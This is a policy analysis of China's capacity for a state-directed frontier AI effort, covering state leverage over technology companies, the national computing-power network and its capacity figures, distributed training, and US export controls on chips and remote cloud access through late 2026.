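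Party committees give the state influence over more of a company's staff. Chinese law requires companies to let Communist Party members organise at work, and most large technology companies have a committee. The state can strengthen these committees by putting pressure on the company. In April 2018, for example, regulators shut ByteDance's popular joke app, Neihan Duanzi, for vulgar content. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly, promised to strengthen the party's role in the company and said he would expand the team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

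Zhang's promise meant the company had to pay 4,000 more reviewers. Zhang made it to keep the company in business after the regulator had closed an app, and the committee had not ordered it on its own initiative. Committees can pass on political expectations and warn managers early about official displeasure. Outsiders rarely see their discussions, so the committees may affect investment more than the public record shows.

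Licensing gives the government a direct veto over products. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to the Chinese public have needed a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August, when regulators approved a first group of products. Alibaba opened its chatbot to the public two weeks later.

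A delay of several months in approval can hurt a company that needs revenue from customers to pay for its chips. But the rules apply to public services, and companies may develop and test models internally without approval. Regulators could in theory refuse a licence until a company contributed to a national project. However, the published cases concern the safety and political content of models' answers, and approval has since become routine enough for hundreds of models to reach the market.

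### Reviews and travel limits

The state can also stop a company from moving its business abroad. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that Chinese founders had started and later moved to Singapore. Despite the move, China's commerce ministry began reviewing the following month whether the deal complied with the country's rules on exports, technology transfers and foreign investment.

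Chinese regulators can badly damage a company that ignores them. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in June 2021 despite official misgivings. Within days the internet regulator opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. In 2022 Didi gave up its New York listing and paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). Other companies could see from Didi's case that listing abroad without official support was risky, even if no one explicitly ordered them not to.

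Travel limits apply the same approach to people. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid trips to the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports and could not travel abroad freely.

Such travel limits help the state keep skilled people and technical secrets in the country. Both would help an AGI effort, and experienced researchers are hard to replace. But researchers who can't go abroad won't necessarily join a state laboratory, and the prospect of losing their passports may discourage some Chinese scientists overseas from coming home.

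### Has Beijing made a company pay for its goals?

The clearest example of companies giving large sums to a political cause is from 2021. That April, regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) for abusing its market power. In August, Xi Jinping promoted "common prosperity", a campaign to reduce inequality. The next day, Tencent doubled its promised spending on social projects to 100 billion yuan, and a few weeks later Alibaba promised 100 billion yuan by 2025. No published order required these promises, but both companies were under investigation and had obvious reasons to make them.

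This shows that political pressure can get technology companies to commit money, even for purposes that won't earn a return. But the sums are small compared with the cost of a frontier AI programme. The two promises came to 200 billion yuan ($30 billion), or 40 billion yuan a year over five years, which is a tenth of the yearly cost of the draft data-centre plan. The companies also chose their own projects and kept control of the money. Tencent still listed the spending as a separate item in its 2025 results.

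An older case is closer to what an AGI effort might require. In 2017 the government wanted private investors in China Unicom, a state-owned telecom operator. Tencent, Baidu, Alibaba and the online retailer JD.com together invested about 27 billion yuan ($4 billion). The shares later traded for years below the price the companies had paid. But the companies received shares and hoped for business with Unicom, so this was an investment that turned out poorly. There is no evidence that the government ordered them to accept a loss.

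Pressing companies to buy Chinese chips is a less visible way for Beijing to make them pay. If a company needs two Chinese chips to do the work of one Nvidia chip, it pays for more electricity, more network equipment and more engineers to adapt its software. The extra cost supports a national goal but doesn't appear in a state budget. It may well be the largest contribution Beijing has obtained from the technology companies, though nobody has published a reliable total. The companies still get chips they can use in their own business, which is very different from paying for a state-owned laboratory.

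There is no documented case of the state ordering a company to finance a national AI project at a loss. A secret order is possible, but one large enough to matter would be hard to hide because Tencent and Alibaba publish quarterly accounts. An unexplained expense of 50 billion yuan would exceed Alibaba's operating profit for the latest six months.

The companies choose to lose money on AI. Tencent reported an adjusted operating profit of 68.1 billion yuan for the third quarter. Without its new AI products, the figure would have been 83.3 billion, so those products cost it about 15 billion yuan ($2.3 billion) in three months. Tencent accepts this loss because it expects customers to pay later. Beijing can rely on the companies to accept such losses only as long as they expect a return.

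### How the companies protect their own interests

Technology companies seldom refuse the government openly. They comply with clear instructions and look for leeway where instructions are less clear. In September 2025, Reuters reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent still wanted Nvidia's chips despite official pressure and were asking for reassurance that their orders would arrive.

The companies can also build abroad, where they are less exposed to Chinese rules on domestic chips. ByteDance is expanding with a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland, which can serve its foreign users. The American restrictions of November 2026 have made building abroad much less useful for advanced accelerators, and so have pushed the companies towards Chinese suppliers more firmly than Beijing's guidance had. Lau told investors that Tencent could still build other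 kinds of capacity overseas, and might work with local partners where it could not supply the chips itself.

Alibaba and Baidu also design their own accelerators, which lets them satisfy the demand for domestic chips without giving Huawei their money or technical plans. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in Hong Kong, which would bring in outside money for chip development. Having several chip designers suits Beijing's industrial policy, but it spreads scarce factory capacity over competing designs. A planner who wanted one large training cluster would prefer the companies to agree on a single design.

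Foreign investors and lenders also limit what the state can ask of the companies. Alibaba has just raised $10 billion from shareholders for its own data centres, and ByteDance owes tens of billions to banks, some of them American. If Beijing took over the companies' AI budgets, investors would demand a higher return or stay away, and the state would have to replace money that the companies now raise themselves.

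Beijing could do less damage by paying the companies for computing capacity. Tencent already rents out accelerators to other companies and gave more of its capacity to this business in 2026. A state laboratory could rent them too, and with regulators' backing it could probably get priority over other customers. The companies would have little reason to object if the price covered their costs. But the money would then have to come from the state budget, and Tencent could not use the rented accelerators for its own models.

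## What is the national computing-power network, and could it train a frontier model?

China is building a national computing-power network that would connect data centres across the country and share out their capacity. A state laboratory could use it to rent computing time from many owners at once. The network grew out of a 2022 programme, "Eastern Data, Western Computing". Most users are on the crowded east coast, where energy is scarce, so the government steered new data centres towards inland provinces with spare land and renewable power.

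The programme has eight national hubs. OhmyNews lists four in large urban regions (Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze delta, Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macau and Chengdu–Chongqing) and four in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. The programme also has ten data-centre clusters and three regions where planners develop computing and power supply together. Balavadze puts public and private investment in the hubs at more than $28 billion.

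In April 2026 China's leaders made the network one of six national infrastructure priorities, as China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports.

### How a job reaches a machine

Unlike a power grid, a computing network moves data and tasks rather than electricity. People's Daily (2026) gives the example of a hospital in Jingzhou, Hubei province, where a radiologist sends a CT scan to an AI diagnostic system over the provincial computing network and gets the first analysis back in under ten seconds.

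In April 2026, MIIT's research institute CAICT described how the network handles a job. Each data centre gives its machines a standard code that records where they are, what they can do and how to reach them. A gateway receives the user's request, and scheduling software matches it to suitable chips. The network then carries the data to those chips, and the user can pay by the card-hour (one accelerator for one hour). Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling product, told People's Daily that the choice of site depends on the job's urgency, its budget and the type of chip required.

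Several organisations run parts of this system. The National Supercomputing Internet has its main node in Zhengzhou. MIIT's platform links the systems of all 31 provinces, and more than 200 suppliers sell about 2,000 computing products on it, according to UDN's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026). China Mobile has its own scheduling hub. MIIT has an action plan to bring nearly all public computing capacity under common standards by 2028.

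Only a small part of China's AI computing capacity is shared so far. At the end of 2025, a national test platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities but could schedule only 110 EFLOPS, or 7% of China's AI capacity, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Another platform had gathered 362 EFLOPS by the end of September 2026, or 14% of the national total at that date, UDN reports. The two figures don't measure growth because they come from different platforms. Some of the 362 EFLOPS is presumably busy with other customers' work.

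### Three investment figures

In 2026 the press reported three large sums for Chinese computing infrastructure, all covering about five years. They measure different things.

The first, about 2 trillion yuan, is the draft data-centre plan that Bloomberg reported in June. Constantin (2026) relays in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* that Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including the chips. China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the network, and its sites would be connected by 2028.

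The NDRC, the central planning agency, publicly gave the second figure at the end of July, when it said it expects 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. Its spokesperson said that this development relies mainly on enterprise investment and leaves "enormous room for private investment", according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026).

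The third is MIIT's September figure of 3.8 trillion yuan for information infrastructure, which also includes 5G base stations, fibre and satellites. That is only 0.1 trillion yuan more than MIIT recorded for the previous five years.

| | June | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | about 2 trillion yuan ($300 billion) | 4 trillion yuan ($600 billion) | 3.8 trillion yuan ($570 billion) |
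| Status | Unpublished draft | Official expectation | Official planning target |
| What it covers | A national network of AI data centres | Computing networks | All information infrastructure |
| Who would invest | Mainly state telecom operators | Mainly enterprises, state-owned and private | Telecom operators and larger internet companies |

A new China Mobile data centre could count towards all three, so adding them up could count it three times. The press has also confused them. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*, for example, gives MIIT's target as 3.7 trillion yuan, which is the amount for the previous five years.

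MIIT's target is hard to reconcile with what companies already spend. At their recent pace, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu would invest between 3.6 and 5 trillion yuan in five years, which is roughly the whole target without counting the telecom operators. MIIT probably counts the companies' spending more narrowly, perhaps leaving out foreign data centres and some equipment. Its target is therefore a poor guide to how much money will go into Chinese AI.

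### Who pays for the network

The "enterprises" in the NDRC's statement include state-owned companies. OhmyNews expects the money to come from the three state telecom operators, the large internet companies, data-centre firms and companies owned by local governments. The central government would set priorities and arrange land, electricity and permits. Most of the 4 trillion yuan therefore comes from organisations other than the central government, and many of them expect a return from paying customers.

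Beijing controls the telecom operators more directly than the others in this group. China Mobile's capital expenditure was 61 billion yuan (about $9.1 billion) in the first half of 2026, 4.5% more than a year earlier. But its investment in computing infrastructure rose 71%, so the company was moving money from telephone networks to computing. China Unicom planned to invest 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in 2026, including 17.5 billion ($2.6 billion) for its computing network.

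These sums are modest compared with what the technology companies spend. China Mobile invested less in six months than Tencent did in the third quarter.

They are also small beside the draft plan, which would cost about 400 billion yuan ($60 billion) a year. At its first-half pace, China Mobile invests about 122 billion yuan a year in everything it builds. If China Telecom invested as much and both companies built only AI data centres, they would cover about 60% of the plan's cost. The rest would have to come from new borrowing or the state. Constantin's article mentions government debt as a source, which would make the draft plan closer to a state-funded programme than the NDRC's 4 trillion yuan is.

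### What 2,592 EFLOPS means

China's official AI computing capacity rose from 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 to 2,592 at the end of September 2026, when it was 146% higher than a year earlier. Converting the September total into H100-equivalents requires knowing its number format. UDN labels the June total, 2,185 EFLOPS, as FP16 (16-bit). The September total continues the same series, so it almost certainly uses FP16 too.

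A 16-bit speed can still be ambiguous because chipmakers often publish two. The "dense" speed applies to ordinary calculations, while the "sparse" speed assumes that the chip can skip zeros that occur in a fixed pattern. The sparse rating is twice as high, but developers seldom reach it when training a model. An H100 is rated at about 989 trillion dense operations per second, or 1,979 trillion sparse ones.

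| Date | Official capacity (EFLOPS) | Million H100s, if dense | Million H100s, if sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 2030 target | 9,800 | 9.9 | 5.0 |

Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese companies at the end of 2025 is about a million, which is between the two official readings for that date. The comparison is rough because Epoch compares chips by their 8-bit speed, and some older chips gain no speed from the smaller format. Even on the dense reading, the 2030 target for the whole country is below the 14 million that five American companies owned at the end of 2025.

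Some published comparisons make the official figure look much stranger than it is. Chen's *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍* relays a claim that the March total was more than 6,000 times the Chinese capacity in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, and that some experts suspect a hidden pool of machines. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, explained the gap more simply, saying that China has stopped submitting its best machines to the ranking and that ratings for AI computing run higher than general ones. The TOP500 test uses 64-bit arithmetic, which is far slower than the lower-precision arithmetic used for AI ratings.

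Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering puts China's share of the world's computing capacity at 21% and the United States' at 46%, according to Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026). Counting only AI chips, Epoch puts China's share at about 5% and the United States' at over 70%. Wu's figures probably include ordinary servers, which contribute little to training.

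The 2030 target looks easy to reach. From September 2026, capacity would have to grow by about 37% a year, a quarter of the latest yearly rate. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast 10,524 EFLOPS by 2030, slightly more than the target. Their forecast for 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* (2026), was 2,576 EFLOPS, which the official total had passed by September. But part of the recent growth may come from better counting. MIIT has ordered automated monitoring of computing capacity in all 31 provinces by the end of 2026, and this may pick up machines that earlier surveys missed.

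Growth from 1,590 to 9,800 EFLOPS would add about 8.3 million H100-equivalents on the dense reading. Dividing the NDRC's investment figure of 4 trillion yuan by that number gives a rough cost of 480,000 yuan ($72,000) per H100-equivalent, including buildings and networks. At that price, the 2 trillion yuan in the draft plan would buy about 4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. This estimate assumes that Chinese suppliers can deliver the chips and that none of the money replaces worn-out equipment.

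### Idle machines in a shortage

Many Chinese data centres stand partly empty while developers such as Tencent can't get enough compute. The rating agency Dagong (2026) describes temporary shortages alongside long-term idleness.

Estimates of how much capacity is idle are poor, partly because they measure different things. The usual figure of 20% to 30%, which Balavadze also cites, is an estimate that no national survey supports. CAICT measures the share of rack space that holds equipment, but chips in a full rack can still be idle. UDN reports that only seven provinces exceeded 75% on this measure.

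Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), puts China's "cloud utilization rate" at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. She attributes the gap to state companies and agencies habitually running their own machines. The rate therefore seems to measure how widely organisations use cloud services, and is weak evidence of how busy the accelerators are.

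A centre can be idle during a shortage for several reasons. The state firms that local governments had counted on as customers often never came. Balavadze reports that many western sites respond too slowly for applications that need an immediate answer. Developers also want recent chips in large numbers, which a small centre with older equipment can't offer. Of these problems, slow responses matter least for training, because nobody is waiting for each result. So a distant centre with good chips could be useful to a laboratory.

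Beijing's remedies start with new projects. The NDRC has begun a national review of data centres and is setting minimum levels of use. Officials are also considering a state-run cloud that would buy or pool spare capacity and sell it from one place. Schaefer sees these measures as a response to export controls. She argues that the state can do little more to speed up chip research, but it can get more work out of the chips China already has.

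A centre that raises the use of its accelerators from 30% to 60% does twice the work without buying new ones. A vice-president of Sugon's Henan subsidiary claimed that scheduling had raised use across the network from under 50% to full load, according to Guiyang Daily (2026). Huanqiu (2026) describes a Beijing weather-forecasting company among the customers of the supercomputing internet, and small users like this can fill spare hours.

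Cao Zhennan, deputy director of a national centre for high-performance computing, made an earlier and more modest claim. He said that the supercomputing internet had raised its members' utilisation by 40% on average in 2024, Huanqiu reports. A centre using 30% of its capacity would have reached 42% if he meant a relative increase, or 70% if he meant percentage points. Both claims come from people involved in the network, and neither shows how much of the extra work was AI training.

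### Why the total cannot train one model

On paper, the official capacity exceeds that of OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. No developer could use it as a single fleet, because the accelerators are spread across many sites and don't work well together.

The first difficulty is the mix of chips. Nvidia, Huawei and the smaller Chinese designers each have their own software. CAICT warns that companies have to rewrite a lot of code to move a model from one maker's chips to another's. Combining different makers' chips in one training run is even harder, because the faster chips sit idle until the slower ones finish unless engineers divide the work precisely.

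China had 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each at the end of September 2026, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026). Together they hold at least 520,000 chips, and could hold many more, since the Zhengzhou cluster alone has 100,000. MIIT had counted the same number of centres in June. National capacity grew by 19% over the next three months, so the new machines went into existing large centres or smaller ones, unless the count was out of date.

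Large centres also lose capacity in operation. Wang Yue of CAICT told Chinese media that two clusters with the same hardware can differ markedly in how much useful work they do. That amount depends on how engineers split up the model and handle congestion between chips, how quickly they recover from faults and how evenly they spread the load. These problems get worse as a cluster grows.

Liu Wenqiang, deputy head of a state institute for the information industry, expects inference, rather than training, to take 85% of China's AI computing capacity by 2030. If the country meets its target, the remaining 15% would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents on the dense reading, which all developers would share.

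### What training across distant sites can do

A developer could try to join several large sites into one training run, but the links between them are the main obstacle.

Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. Each site works on different data and calculates how every parameter should change. In ordinary training, the two sites must combine these changes after each step. At 16 bits per parameter, each site has to send the other 2 terabytes. A link of 400 gigabits per second, the minimum for new long-distance lines in MIIT's plan, takes 40 seconds to carry this. If the calculations for one step take 20 seconds, the accelerators are idle two-thirds of the time.

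Developers can overlap some of the communication with the calculations, and can also buy more links. Ten such links would reduce the wait to 4 seconds. That many links would be expensive but possible between a few big sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its leading model of 2023, across several data centres connected by its own fast network.

The delay between hubs, which official reports emphasise, is a smaller problem for this kind of job. Huanqiu reports that a signal takes up to about 20 milliseconds to travel between any two of the eight hubs. That is thousands of times longer than between neighbouring chips in a cluster, but it adds little to a 20-second training step if the sites exchange data only once per step. Developers have to keep the constant exchanges between parts of a model within one site.

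The other solution is to exchange data less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for, say, 100 steps, and the sites then combine the copies. In the example above, they would calculate for 2,000 seconds and wait for 40, so even with a single link they would spend only 2% of their time waiting. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a method of this type, called DiLoCo, in 2023. It matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, but on models with at most 400 million parameters. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a 10-billion-parameter model, a hundredth of the size of the one in the example, on machines on three continents.

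The copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. Each site also needs enough accelerators to train the full model at a reasonable speed. The method therefore helps a developer with three or four large sites far more than one with a thousand small ones. CAICT still considers clusters of 10,000 accelerators irreplaceable for training models above a trillion parameters.

Some Chinese suppliers are more optimistic about combining sites. Fang Lei of the computing company Jiuzhang told China Securities Journal that a model developer could buy capacity from two suppliers and use both sites together over a fast private network. He also said yearly rental costs had fallen from over 1 million yuan to between 200,000 and 300,000 yuan ($30,000 to $45,000). That is cheap, but Fang sells computing power, and he may have meant running separate jobs at each site. Dowson Tong, who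 runs Tencent's cloud business, was more cautious and said matching different jobs to different machines is a very complex problem.

Small experiments are much easier to spread across sites, and so is much of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. Remote sites can generate the attempts and send them back as text, which takes up very little space, while a central cluster updates the model.

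### Using the network for a frontier model

Whether a single centre in the network could train a frontier model depends on which year's models are the standard. GPT-4, the standard in 2023, was trained on 25,000 chips, probably Nvidia A100s. Each A100 is rated at about a third of an H100, so the same run would need about 8,000 H100s. Any of the 52 large centres could do that run if its chips matched the H100. With 10,000 chips half as fast, it would take 60% longer. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic had 47 times as much compute as a centre with 10,000 H100s.

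Training a current frontier model would require one of the few very large sites. Zhengzhou is the obvious candidate, although leading developers had completed full training runs on only about 10,000 of its accelerators. A private campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, may eventually be larger. The energy technology company Envision opened an AI data centre there in August 2026 with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, slightly more than OpenAI's whole fleet drew at the end of 2025. Filling such a site can take years, and Envision's would still need the chips.

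The network might help a state-directed AGI effort most by freeing a large cluster for one laboratory. Officials could move the cluster's other users to spare machines elsewhere, and the laboratory could run its experiments at other sites at the same time. If all 362 EFLOPS on the national platform are AI capacity with dense ratings, they equal about 370,000 H100-equivalents, or 40% of what OpenAI probably used for research at the end of 2025. To use all of that, the state would have to pay many owners and push out their existing customers, and the laboratory's engineers would have to adapt their software to each type of chip.

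## How many advanced chips can China still buy, smuggle or rent?

An AGI effort needs accelerators to fill its new data centres, and the best ones are American. Chinese developers can import them under a US licence, buy smuggled ones, or rent them in foreign data centres ("remote access"). By December 2026 few were arriving legally, because Washington had tightened its rules and Beijing had held back most of the chips that Washington had approved.

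### US controls since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Its limits covered a chip's calculating speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023, which ended sales of both. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the newer H200's calculating speed but plenty of fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

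Each redesign gave Nvidia another year or more of legal sales. The figures below come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which draws on Epoch AI's data.

| Nvidia chip | Legal sales to China | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
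| H20 | Late 2023 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

With a small number from Nvidia's rival AMD, legal purchases came to about 460,000 H100-equivalents.

Washington also tried to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) expanded US controls on goods that foreign factories make with American technology. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip imports by countries including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) put the cap at roughly 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

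In April 2025 BIS began to require a licence for the H20, but it relented in July. Beijing then told companies to stop buying the chip, citing security concerns. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reported that about 700,000 H20s, equivalent to about 105,000 H100s, were idle. Much the same happened a year later with a far better chip.

### The H200 from both sides

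In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 if the US government received 25%, according to Evertiq's *Trump approves limited Nvidia H200 AI chip exports to China* (2025). Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained banned. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but calculates at the same speed, so each one counts as one H100-equivalent.

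BIS published the formal rule in January 2026. The rule also covers AMD's MI325X, and BIS reviews each application separately. The chips must be independently tested in the United States, and sales to China are limited to half the quantity that American customers buy (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). Buyers must also record who uses the chips, and they may not resell them or give outsiders unauthorised remote access (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026).

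Chinese officials were slower to decide. They asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed and considered making them buy Chinese chips as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Nvidia hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 chips by mid-February, but Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported on 22 December that Beijing had not yet approved any purchase.

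Later reports seem to conflict mainly because they describe different months. By May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, but none had arrived. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The same month, The Information reported that Beijing would let companies buy limited quantities for training, probably fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference.

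Deliveries then picked up. In early November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s over the previous few months. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, without explaining why. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

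The $2.4 billion sales figure looks too low to account for a stockpile of 600,000 chips. A server with eight H200s cost about 2 million yuan ($300,000) on China's unofficial market in autumn 2025. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips. Nvidia charges less for chips alone, so it probably sold more than that, but the number is unlikely to be close to 600,000. Nvidia may have sold some of the stockpile in an earlier quarter or still own part of it. The 600,000 figure also comes from only two unnamed people.

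If the stockpile is that large, it exceeds everything China had legally bought from American chipmakers by the end of 2025 and equals about two-thirds of the compute OpenAI was probably using for research at that time. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, concludes that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

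Beijing could therefore equip a large programme fairly quickly by letting these chips in, as long as neither Nvidia nor Washington blocked delivery. Putting them in a single state laboratory would be harder. BIS approved sales to named buyers, including 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). Those companies would break the licence terms if they handed their chips to the state. American officials could do little about chips already on the mainland, but they could refuse further licences.

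Further licences have become less likely. Eastland and Ford found in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that 272,000 of the approved chips were for four companies now on the Pentagon's list of firms it accuses of helping China's military. Congress is considering a bill that would let it block individual licences.

CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, weaker chips that comply with the export rules, in an order worth over $35 billion. If each card were as fast as an H20, an assumption made only to show scale, the order would add about 450,000 H100-equivalents. But Beijing blocked a similar earlier card, the RTX Pro 6000D, and may block this one too.

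### How much computing power does China rent abroad?

Renting let Chinese companies use chips that they could not legally import. After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, more of them trained models in South-East Asian data centres owned by non-Chinese companies, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*. DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China, because it had bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans.

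The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that Washington had deliberately left this business alone because it earned American companies money, let the US government see some of what Chinese companies were doing, and allowed Washington to threaten to cut them off later. But BIS refused applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million accelerators in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026).

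Estimates of rented capacity are very uncertain because cloud companies don't publish what their Chinese customers use. ChinaTalk added up known projects, the largest of them a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and allowed for undiscovered ones. Its median estimate was about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million.

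The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that without the new American rule, remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

Chinese developers can probably use rented machines abroad for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in communicating with them. A developer can place a whole run in one foreign data centre, where the chips exchange data locally, and several Chinese laboratories have trained that way. A reader of the ChinaTalk article suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

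For a state-directed AGI effort, keeping the work secret would be a bigger problem than delay. Officials would be training their most important model on machines that a foreign company operates and that the US government can have switched off.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The US House of Representatives had already passed a bill against remote access in January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). BIS issued its rule in November, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, of diverting chips to China. bdnews24 (2026) describes the rule as the Commerce Department's attempt to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

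The rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere outside the United States gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". It covers any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (National Law Review, 2026). It therefore applies to a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance.

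BIS calculates total processing performance by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s, or about 300 of Nvidia's B200s, which are 2.5 times as fast.

A Japanese data centre with 10,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to a Chinese developer without a licence, but it needs one to rent out 2,000. Two sites that share workloads also need a licence if each rents the developer 500, because BIS counts linked data centres together. The same rules apply if the developer rents through an intermediary.

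The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. If the data centre bought its H100s for Japanese customers and later wants to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese customer, it must apply first. Chip sellers have to check who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't say, the seller must resolve the question before shipping.

BIS decides each application on its merits, so the rule is not a complete ban. If a company files a notice, the rule also exempts computing power used only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that picks videos for viewers. That could help ByteDance run TikTok abroad, but it could not use the exempt machines to train a general model.

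Shipping the restricted chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also requires a licence, even if no Chinese customer is involved, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their shipments monthly.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have accelerators made abroad. A foundry, or contract chipmaker, must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless it has evidence to the contrary. BIS has removed two ways of providing that evidence when the designer or its parent is Chinese. In most such cases, the designer must now be approved or authorised by BIS.

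The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already renting out more than the limit may continue until 17 February 2027. BIS confirmed in guidance on 1 December that they will need a licence after that date.

A Chinese developer could still get around the rule by renting 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected data centres. It could use the 14,000 chips for experiments, but not for one large training run. Some companies are also looking for capacity in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious Chinese ties, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Industry insiders quoted in the article think this is risky and doubt it will produce clusters large enough to train new models.

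### What the laboratories have lost so far

Chinese laboratories began to report delays within weeks. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but one person familiar with the matter said the new restrictions could push it into 2027. The article also reports that the gap between major releases at Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company loses all its overseas computing power.

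GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule, so the rule may explain only part of its delay. American companies have also been trying to stop Chinese developers from training models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that these efforts will first slow updates to existing models, while the loss of rented chips will hurt the large training runs behind new flagship models more.

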